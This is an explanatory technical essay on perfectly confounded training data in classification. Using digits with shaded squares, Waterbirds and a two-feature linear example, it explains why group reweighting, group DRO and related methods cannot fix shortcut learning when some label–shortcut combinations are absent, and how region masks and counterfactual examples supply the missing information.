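# Perfectly confounded training data and the limits of group reweighting

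## What it means for training data to be perfectly confounded

A classifier's training data are perfectly confounded when a feature that should not matter predicts the label in every example. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a small case of this from handwritten digits in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They put a gray square in a random corner of each training image and set the square's shade according to the digit, brightest for 0 and a step darker for each digit up to 9. In the test images, they picked the shades at random. A network can label the training images correctly by learning the shapes of the digits or by using only the shade of the square.

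The label here is the digit, 0 to 9. The core feature is the part of the input that should decide the label, which here is the shape of the strokes. The shade of the square is a shortcut feature, which many papers call a "spurious feature", because it predicts the label in training but should not decide it. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, such as all the 3s with the shade paired with 3. Ten digits and ten shades make a hundred possible groups, but the training set contains examples from only ten. A counterexample is a real example whose shortcut value doesn't match its label, such as a 3 with the shade paired with 7.

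Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) define groups this way in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, and use "majority groups" for those where the shortcut and label agree. Some shortcuts are continuous, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) splits them into "present" and "absent" before forming groups.

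### The table of label against shortcut

With two digits and two shades, the groups fit in a two-by-two table. The invented counts below describe three training sets of 1,000 images each.

| | Mild: light square | Mild: dark square | Severe: light square | Severe: dark square | Perfect: light square | Perfect: dark square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 350 | 150 | 495 | 5 | 500 | 0 |
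| Digit 1 | 150 | 350 | 5 | 495 | 0 | 500 |

A rule that uses only the square and answers 0 whenever it is light gets 700 images right in the mild set, 990 in the severe set and all 1,000 in the perfect set. A rule based on shape gets all 1,000 right in every set, if the digits are legible. The two rules therefore give different answers on 300 images in the mild set, ten in the severe set and none in the perfectly confounded set. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measure this with the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the shortcut rule gives the true label. It is 0.5 for balanced data and 1 for what they call a complete spurious correlation.

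The small step from 99% to 100% changes the problem. With ten counterexamples left, the shade rule scores 99% on average but 0% in two of the four groups, so anyone who checks the groups separately will catch it. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a well-known severe case, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background fits the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. A network trained in the ordinary way, until it fit every training image, reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. An algorithm can still give the 56 images in the smallest group more weight.

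Collected data often have all four cells filled. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) tabulates a collection of professional biographies with 42,130 male and 34,618 female professors, and 1,127 male and 11,189 female nurses. Sometimes the shortcut is a looser pattern than gender. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) measures one in a task where a model judges how two sentences relate. A classifier that saw only the second sentence reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% for the full input.

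Many of the perfectly confounded sets in the literature are artificial, often made by deleting two cells from a full table. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which it describes as a worst case because gender then predicts profession without error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same kind of split. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentions the ambiance and no negative one does, leaving 4,038 training examples, and tests on 4,279 counterexamples. Such sets are useful for finding out what a method does when two cells are empty, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary data collection leaves two cells empty.

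*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites chest X-ray models that diagnosed pneumonia partly from hospital tags in the image. If every pneumonia scan came from one hospital and every healthy scan from another, the tag would match the diagnosis in every scan, and the two would be perfectly confounded. Data for adapting language models carries similar risks. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a curated dataset contains many incidental properties of the collection process.

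### Three ways of training and two kinds of added information

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss (a measure of error) over the training set. Every example counts equally, so the ten counterexamples in the severe table carry 1% of the weight in the average.

Group reweighting gives each group a weight in the loss, usually a larger one for rare groups. If all four groups in the severe table have equal weight, those ten images account for half of the total weight. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest loss among the groups in the training data. Both methods require a group label for every training example.

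A region mask is a per-example annotation of the input positions that should not affect the prediction. For a digit with its square in the lower left corner, the mask marks the pixels of that corner. It does not indicate what the right shade would have been or which digit the shade goes with. Heo and colleagues present masks as a way to narrow down a task that the labels alone do not fully specify, and note that a mask usually targets a known shortcut.

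A counterfactual example is a synthesized input whose shortcut feature has been changed while its core feature and label stay the same. For example, an image of a 3 could have its square repainted in the shade associated with 7, with the strokes and the label 3 left unchanged. The edited image serves the same purpose as a counterexample if the editing left the 3 intact.

### Why the data cannot settle which rule is right

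This difficulty is a case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those predictors may behave very differently on data from other sources.

One of their examples comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, case counts grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of these values produce the same early curve, so the counts determine the growth rate but not the two values behind it. Two fits that match the observed weeks equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

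Large networks that score alike on ordinary test data can also differ on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On the usual test images, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers should account for variation between seeds before claiming that one medical-imaging model beats another.

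Perfect confounding is a particularly clear case of underspecification because we can name the competing rules. Networks trained from different seeds won't necessarily differ, though, since they may all learn the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues made tiny color images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same color and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule sorts the images perfectly, yet the network learned the corner rule at every restart. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the same network learned the top-row rule. The network could therefore learn either rule, and the training procedure determined which one it learned.

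When several rules fit the training data, a preference for simpler ones can sometimes select the intended rule. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of training photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does this when the pixel is red and swaps the answers otherwise. Both rules fit the training data, but they give opposite answers on test images where the pixel is yellow. A preference for rules that use few features excludes the second rule, because it needs the pixel as well as the animal.

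That preference does not help with the digits, because shape and shade are one feature each. Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for test data that match the training data on the features used by the learned rule or the true one. For a network that learned the shade, the test data must therefore match the training data on shape and shade together, and a test set with random shades does not.

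A preference for simple rules can even favor the wrong one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network trained on data where the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, while the shortcut is a single input. The paper proves that standard gradient training prioritizes the shortcut, although the data contain counterexamples to it.

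A held-out test set does not help if it comes from the same source as the training data. Splitting a perfectly confounded dataset at random produces two perfectly confounded parts, with the same two cells empty in each. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of cows that always stand on grass and camels that always stand on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds would both label every such photograph correctly, including new ones, so a larger sample from the same source would not distinguish them either.

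The held-out score may favor the shortcut. Some handwritten digits are hard to read, and Ross and colleagues' network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without squares. The squares don't have this problem, so a rule that used only their shade could score 100% on held-out images from the training source. A researcher who picked the model with the best score would then pick that one.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the shortcut holds information that the core feature lacks, so the best predictor for the training source has to use it, as with surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. In the second, the core feature would have been enough, but the training data lack the combinations of shortcut and core feature that would distinguish a rule based on one from a rule based on the other. Perfectly confounded digits are mostly a failure of the second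 kind, though the first also occurs to a small extent where the handwriting is poor.

### When only one cell is empty

Some datasets that are taken to be perfectly confounded have only one empty cell instead of two. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a collection of skin-lesion images in which colored patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 19,370 benign images, 9,209 of them with patches, and 2,284 malignant images. A rule based only on patches cannot distinguish the other 10,161 benign images from the malignant ones, so a model has to learn something about lesions to do well on the whole set. The data do not determine how the model will treat a malignant lesion with a patch.

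One remedy is to discard the patched images and train on the rest, which Rieger and colleagues did as a comparison. Perfect confounding rules that out, because removing the images with light squares would also remove every 0.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a more formal reason to distinguish the cases. They train on three of the four Waterbirds groups and leave out waterbirds on land. Taking landbirds on land, subtracting landbirds on water and adding waterbirds on water gives the missing group, because "landbird" and "water" cancel. A model that fits the three groups exactly also gets the fourth right if bird and background each contribute a separate term to the log-probability of an image, which may not be true of photographs.

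The same paper proves that this kind of extrapolation cannot go beyond combinations that can be written as weighted sums of the training combinations, with weights that add up to one. If the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, every such sum gives "waterbird" and "water" the same total weight, so none can represent waterbirds on land. This is true even under an assumption that makes extrapolation possible when only one combination is missing.

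A shortcut value can also be missing from training, as with the pixel that is always red. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats this as a separate type of shift, called attribute generalization. A shortcut with only one value in training can't help predict the label, whereas under perfect confounding both shades are common and each one determines the label.

A single labeled 3 with the wrong shade would show that the shade rule is false, just as one labeled cow in a desert would rule out the background rule in Lee and colleagues' example. The training source will never supply such an example. The remaining question is what other information could single out the intended rule, and where it could come from.

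## Why reweighting and group DRO have nothing to work with

Group reweighting and group DRO change how much each training example counts, but they add no examples. The severe set has ten counterexamples, and giving them more weight can be enough. If there are no counterexamples, no choice of weights gives the digit's shape an advantage over the square's shade.

### The two objectives

Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example, and $\hat p_g$ for the share of training examples that belong to group $g$. Group reweighting minimizes

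$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \text{usually with } w_g = \frac{1}{\hat p_g}.$$

Sagawa and colleagues use these weights in their study of overparameterization so that every group contributes equally. In the severe set of 1,000 digits, each image in a five-image group gets a weight of 200 and each image in a 495-image group gets about 2.02, so each group's weights add up to 1,000.

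Group DRO has no fixed weights. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest number. On both sides, $g$ runs only over groups that occur in the training data.

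The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues updates $q$ and $\theta$ in turn. Suppose all four groups of the severe set start with a weight of 0.25. The algorithm picks a group at random, with equal probability regardless of size, and draws one example from it. Say it draws a 0 with a dark square, on which the model has a loss of 2. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \cdot 2}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 1.22, and after the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the group has 0.289 and the others have 0.237 each. The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on the drawn example, scaled by 0.289. A well-fitted example with a loss of 0.05 would have raised its group's weight by only half a percent before rescaling. Over many rounds, weight builds up on the groups that the model gets wrong.

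### What remains when two cells are empty

The perfectly confounded set contains only two groups, which are the two classes. Each holds half of the images, so every image gets a weight of 2 and the reweighted loss is twice the ordinary loss. Group DRO can still move weight from the 0s to the 1s, which helps if the model is worse at 1s. But it cannot detect whether the model does worse on 0s with dark squares, because the set contains none.

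The shade rule makes no training errors, so its weighted error is zero for any weights, even weights chosen image by image, and its worst-group error is also zero. No rule can do better. Training uses a smooth loss instead of an error count, but this makes little difference because multiplying the rule's output by a large constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero in both groups at once. The shape rule can at best match the shade rule, and extra weight on the class with more illegible digits increases the shape rule's weighted error.

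Group DRO depends on a conflict between groups, even when all four cells contain examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network large enough to fit every training image brought the loss of every group close to zero, and that group DRO then did no better than ordinary training in the worst group. Group DRO helped once they stopped training early or strongly penalized large weights, which kept the network from fitting every image. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training did poorly on the smallest group, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images. Group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%.

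With two empty cells, the same penalty creates no such conflict. The shade rule fits both remaining groups without memorizing any images, so the restriction that made group DRO useful on Waterbirds does not exclude it.

### Missing overlap

Reweighting can also estimate how a model would do on data with a different mix of groups. To estimate the error on a test set with equal groups, we weight each training example by its group's share of the test set divided by that group's share of the training set. In the severe set, this weight is 0.25/0.005 = 50 for a counterexample. The shade rule gets ten images wrong, so its estimated error is 10 × 50/1,000, or 50%, the same as its error on the balanced test set.

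In the perfectly confounded set, the weight for a 0 with a dark square would be 0.25/0, which is undefined. The two observed groups each get a weight of 0.25/0.5 and together represent only half of the test set. The weighted error of the shade rule is zero, but its true error is 50%.

The training data here violate overlap, the condition that every combination that matters at test time has some probability in training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) states separate overlap conditions for the core features and the shortcut features. The confounded digits meet both, since each digit and each shade occurs in training, but some pairs of digit and shade that matter at test time do not. Reweighting cannot restore those pairs, because a weight only multiplies the probability an example already has,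 and theirs is zero.

### A linear classifier with two features

A classifier with only two weights is simple enough to follow through training. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, let the core feature equal $y$, and let the shortcut equal $3y$. The training data then contain only (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign. The margin on an example is this sum times the label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The margin is $w_1 + 3w_2$ on every training example.

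When both classifier weights start at zero and gradient descent reduces the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, each example pushes them along $yx$, its features times its label. This direction is (1, 3) both for (1, 3) with label +1 and for (−1, −3) with label −1. Giving an example a thousand times more weight makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction. The classifier therefore ends up at $c(1, 3)$ for some positive number $c$, however the examples are weighted and however long training lasts. A penalty on the size of the classifier weights only makes $c$ smaller.

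The margin on the training data is $c(1 + 9) = 10c$. Flipping the shortcut turns an example with label +1 into (1, −3). The margin is then $c(1 - 9) = -8c$, so the classifier gets every flipped example wrong. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, fit the training data perfectly and would also get the flipped examples right, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them however these data are reweighted.

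### What one counterexample changes

If we add a single counterexample, (1, −3) with label +1, to 999 examples of the old kind, it pushes the model's weights along (1, −3). The table gives the direction of the first step for several example weights on the counterexample, with every other example weighted 1. Each direction is scaled so that its core component is 1.

| Weight on the counterexample | Direction of the first step | Margin on the counterexample |
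|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2.994) | −7.98 |
| 500 | (1, 0.999) | −2.00 |
| 800 | (1, 0.332) | 0.004 |
| 999 | (1, 0) | 1 |

With no extra weight, the counterexample barely changes the direction of the gradient step. Once it weighs about 80% as much as all the other examples combined, the classifier gets it right after one step. When its weight equals their combined weight, its effect on the shortcut's coefficient cancels theirs, and this continues at later steps because both kinds of example then have the same margin. Group DRO can find a suitable weight without anyone setting it in advance, because it increases the counterexample's weight relative to the others as long as the counterexample has the higher loss.

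In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyze this two-feature setting for data with some counterexamples. They look at the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given size. Under some conditions, gradient descent approaches this classifier if training continues forever. In our example, the classifier is (1, 0) if the data contain any counterexamples, however rare, and lies along (1, 3) if they contain none. Removing the last counterexample therefore changes which classifier training approaches, while going from ten counterexamples to one changes how long training takes to get close to it.

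Gradient descent can take a very long time to reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Gradient descent picks up the shortcut in its first steps, when all examples have about the same loss, and by the time the counterexamples dominate the loss, the gradients have become small. Upweighting the counterexamples prevents this early reliance on the shortcut.

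This argument assumes the model has too few parameters to memorize anything. A large network can use the shortcut for most of the data and memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds with the reweighted loss. The best small model, with 90 random features, had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had 42.4% at best. Nagarajan and colleagues give a geometric reason, which is that fitting a few exceptions takes much smaller model weights than fitting the whole dataset from the core features. So one counterexample may not stop a real network from relying on the shortcut, even when heavily upweighted, though it does give upweighting an example to act on.

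### Allowing for changes within a group

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to protect against changes in the examples within each group, as well as changes in the mix of groups. Its algorithm draws an example from a group, moves the model's internal representation of it a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss, and then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO. The allowed distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups get more protection.

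They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for group DRO. In a similar test with photographs of celebrities, the smallest group was blond men, who wore no glasses in the training photographs but did in the test photographs. The gap was wider there, with 72.1% compared with 59.8% for group DRO.

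The method needs training examples from every group, and in both tests the smallest group had some. For an empty group the distance would be $\epsilon/\sqrt{0}$, and there would be no example to move. The linear example gives little reason to expect that moving a waterbird on water far enough would produce something like a waterbird on land. Once the weights lie along (1, 3), the direction that raises the loss fastest points back toward zero along the same line. The moved example therefore stays on that line, and until it passes zero it still pushes the weights along (1, 3).

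### Inferring the groups from errors

Group labels are expensive, so several methods look for counterexamples among the examples that a first model gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps. It then trains a second model on the same data, with many copies of each example the first model misclassified. This works well on data with a few counterexamples, because the first model tends to learn the shortcut and fail on the exceptions. Averaged over four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

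Under perfect confounding, a first model that has learned the shade makes no errors, so the collection of misclassified images is empty and the second round is ordinary training. In the linear example, the model reaches zero errors after a single step. Liu and colleagues limit the first round partly to avoid an empty collection, but stopping earlier does not help here. Any images the model then misclassifies, perhaps badly written ones, still have the shade that goes with their digit, so repeating them supports the shade rule as much as the shape rule.

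Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The loss of the first favors examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second network gives each example the weight

$$\frac{\text{loss of the first network}}{\text{loss of the first network} + \text{loss of the second network}}.$$

A counterexample is hard for the first network, so it gets a weight close to 1. On colored digits with 0.5% counterexamples, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Without counterexamples, the formula still gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, but every image fits the shade rule, so the zero-error argument still applies.

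*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) describes a method that identifies likely counterexamples and then emphasizes them, but acknowledges that the method is "not applicable" when the training set is completely biased. The paper also reports that on data with no bias, the method tended to pick out hard examples instead.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 94%, almost as good as one trained on gray backgrounds. The first network could recognize the birds, but its final layer also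 gave a lot of weight to the background.

Their remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, on a small set in which all groups are equally common. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. But perfectly confounded training data lacks some groups entirely, so the small set has to come from elsewhere. The last layer is a linear classifier, and retraining it on perfectly confounded images repeats the problem of the two-feature example, with learned features in place of $y$ and $3y$.

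The small set does not need to be perfectly balanced. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) varied the number of examples from the worst groups. On average over four datasets, the first quarter of these examples gave 67% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the results became inconsistent when fewer than ten worst-group images remained.

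They also found that balancing only the classes, without any group labels, gave 92.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as balancing the groups. But the held-out Waterbirds images used for retraining show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so they already include the counterexamples. If these images were perfectly confounded, balancing the classes would balance the two groups that exist and leave the other two empty.

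### Several environments with the same shortcut

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses data from several sources, called environments, to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose the shade matches the digit in 80% of the images from one environment and 90% from another. The digit's probability given the shade then differs between the environments, so IRM penalizes relying on the shade. If the match is 100% in both, this difference disappears. A classifier that uses only the shade then has zero error in each environment, so it is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's condition.

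More environments of this kind do not help. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the core feature and the shortcut are each 0 or 1, the label equals the core feature, and the shortcut matches the label more than half the time but not always. Every linear classifier whose weight on the core feature is larger than the absolute value of its weight on the shortcut has zero error in all training environments and passes IRM's test, even with infinitely many environments. If the shortcut always matches the label, the same calculation shows that every classifier whose two weights have a positive sum also passes with zero error, including those that give the core feature no weight.

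The number of environments matters more when the core feature is noisy. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), a linear version of IRM finds the right predictor when there are enough environments, but with too few, a predictor that uses only shortcut features can have a lower training loss than the right one. For nonlinear models, the paper shows that IRM fails unless the training environments come close to covering all possible environments. Sources that all have the same perfect shortcut fall far short of this coverage.

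### When the network prefers the core feature anyway

This argument does not prove that a network trained on confounded data will use the shortcut. In the linear example, the result depends on the relative size of the features. If the shortcut were $y/3$ instead of $3y$, every example would push the weights along (1, 1/3). With the shortcut flipped, the margin would be proportional to 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, which is positive, so the classifier would be right on every flipped example despite seeing none in training.

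Networks can show the same asymmetry. Nam and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits in images where color matched the digit 99% of the time. Its accuracy on balanced data was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they made color the label and the digit the shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as with unbiased training. They concluded that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. Both experiments included 1% counterexamples, so the number of counterexamples doesn't explain the difference.

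*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines this preference using features that each predict the label perfectly. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

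To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features between test examples. The network's performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simplest feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by standard gradient methods on a small dataset of this type, relies almost entirely on the simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that such results depend on datasets built so that the features are easy to name. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and a more rigorous treatment of it for these networks.

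Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images. They placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues used similar stacked images, with the digit as the shortcut and no counterexamples, and measured a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, they could still recover the core feature from inside the network using balanced data. They could not recover it well when the lower half showed cars and trucks, so the gap in difficulty affects what the network learns as well as which feature it uses.

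Shah and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in real data are often simple too, which would explain why they do so much damage. This is plausible for a background color or a gray square, but their experiments used constructed datasets, so it remains a hypothesis about real data.

Networks can prefer the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In one experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, but the networks still used the simple one and stopped at about 95%. Averaging several independently trained networks did not fix this. But when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same kind of network learned the complex features and reached 100% with no more examples than before.

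## What a mask or a counterfactual example adds in theory

Region masks and counterfactual examples both add to the data the claim that the prediction should not change when the shortcut changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this claim formally. Let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if the shortcut had value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all shortcut values $z$ and $z'$. For the digits, this means that $f$ gives an image of a 3 the same label whichever of the ten shades we paint the square.

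### Why the labels cannot supply the claim

This definition compares an image with versions of it that nobody observed, so observed data cannot confirm that a classifier satisfies it. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive testable consequences. If the label causes the input, as when someone decides to write a 3 and then writes it, an invariant classifier's outputs must be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. They encourage this by penalizing the difference between, for example, the outputs for 0s with light squares and for 0s with dark squares. The perfectly confounded set has no 0s with dark squares, so every classifier satisfies the condition there, including the shade rule.

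For some data in which the input causes the label, the testable condition is that a classifier's outputs are independent of the shortcut across the whole dataset. Perfect confounding makes this condition too strong, because the shortcut and the label are then effectively the same variable. A classifier passes only if its outputs have the same distribution for both labels, which excludes both the shape rule and the shade rule. Even when all four cells contain examples, these tests are weak evidence of counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that passing them implies nothing about how close a classifier comes to it.

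The labels also don't determine which feature is the core one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes that produce identical data when their two environments are pooled in equal parts. In the first process, a digit's shape determines the label with 25% noise, and the color matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the color determines the label with 15% noise, and the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. After pooling, the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the color matches it 85% of the time under both processes, and each combination of shape, color and label has the same frequency under both.

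They built both versions with real digit images and tried a method that infers the environments from a first model's behavior. It reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the core feature and 17.8% when color was. The method filled in the missing information with a built-in preference that was right for only one of the datasets.

Someone has to assert which changes are irrelevant to the label. A person can draw a mask, a program can find a colored patch, and a generator can edit an image for a person or another model to check. Unlike a mask, a counterfactual example also pairs the label with another value of the shortcut, so it fills an empty cell of the label-by-shortcut table.

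### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues turn masks into a term in the loss. Let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input position $d$ should not affect the prediction for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. They minimize

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

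The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second sums the squared derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the input at each masked position. The gray square covers 16 of a digit image's 784 pixels, so each image contributes 16 derivatives. The third is a standard penalty on large model weights. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

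If an example has no mask, its $A_{nd}$ are all zero and so is the second term, so the training set can mix masked and unmasked examples. Ross and colleagues shrank gradients at irrelevant positions because they could not know how large the gradients at relevant positions should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because masks drawn by people can be imprecise.

The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows why this helps when reweighting cannot. Its training examples were (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1, and each one pushed the weights along (1, 3). The mask marks the second feature. The classifier's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its slope in the masked feature is $w_2$ for every input. To keep the algebra short, we can penalize that slope directly. (The derivative of the log-probabilities would multiply $w_2^2$ by a factor between 0 and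 1 that grows with the margin.) The objective is then

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(w_1+3w_2)}\big) + \lambda_1 w_2^2 + \lambda_2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The logistic loss pulls $w_2$ upward three times as hard as $w_1$. At the minimum, the penalties balance both pulls, which gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{3\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

Without the mask, $\lambda_1 = 0$ and the ratio is 3, as before. When $\lambda_1 = 299\lambda_2$, the ratio is 0.01. The classifier correctly classifies examples with a flipped shortcut when $w_1 > 3w_2$, which requires $\lambda_1 > 8\lambda_2$. A weak penalty therefore reduces reliance on the shortcut, but the classifier still gets every flipped example wrong. If $\lambda_2$ is zero, $w_1$ grows without limit during training while $w_2$ shrinks toward zero.

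### Adding the missing examples

The counterfactual of (1, 3) is (1, −3), which keeps the label +1 and pushes the weights along (1, −3). Adding one edited copy of each original therefore has the same effect as giving the single counterexample in the previous section a weight of 999, and the shortcut's weight stays at zero.

Edits can go wrong in several ways. The table shows the first step from zero weights when every original has one edited copy. As before, each direction is scaled so its core component is 1.

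| Edited copy of (1, 3), with label +1 | Effect of the edit | Direction of the first step | Margin on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | flips the shortcut | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | blanks the shortcut | (1, 1.5) | −3.5 |
| (1, 3) | changes nothing | (1, 3) | −8 |
| (−1, −3) | flips the shortcut and the core feature | no step | 0 |

Blanking the shortcut is less effective at first than flipping it, because the blanked copy does not offset the original's effect on $w_2$. Long training can make up for this, since the maximum-margin classifier for (1, 3) and (1, 0) is again (1, 0). If an editor flips the shortcut in most copies but leaves it unchanged in a share $s$, the first step is along (1, 3$s$). After that step, the classifier gets flipped examples right only if $s$ is below 1/9.

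In language research, "counterfactual" often refers to a different edit, in which a person changes the core feature and the label but leaves everything else alone. For (1, 3) this gives (−1, 3) with label −1, which also pushes the weights along (1, −3). Both kinds of edit fill the same empty cells. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a linear model that editing the core feature leads to weights that ignore the shortcut, provided the edits change every part of that feature.

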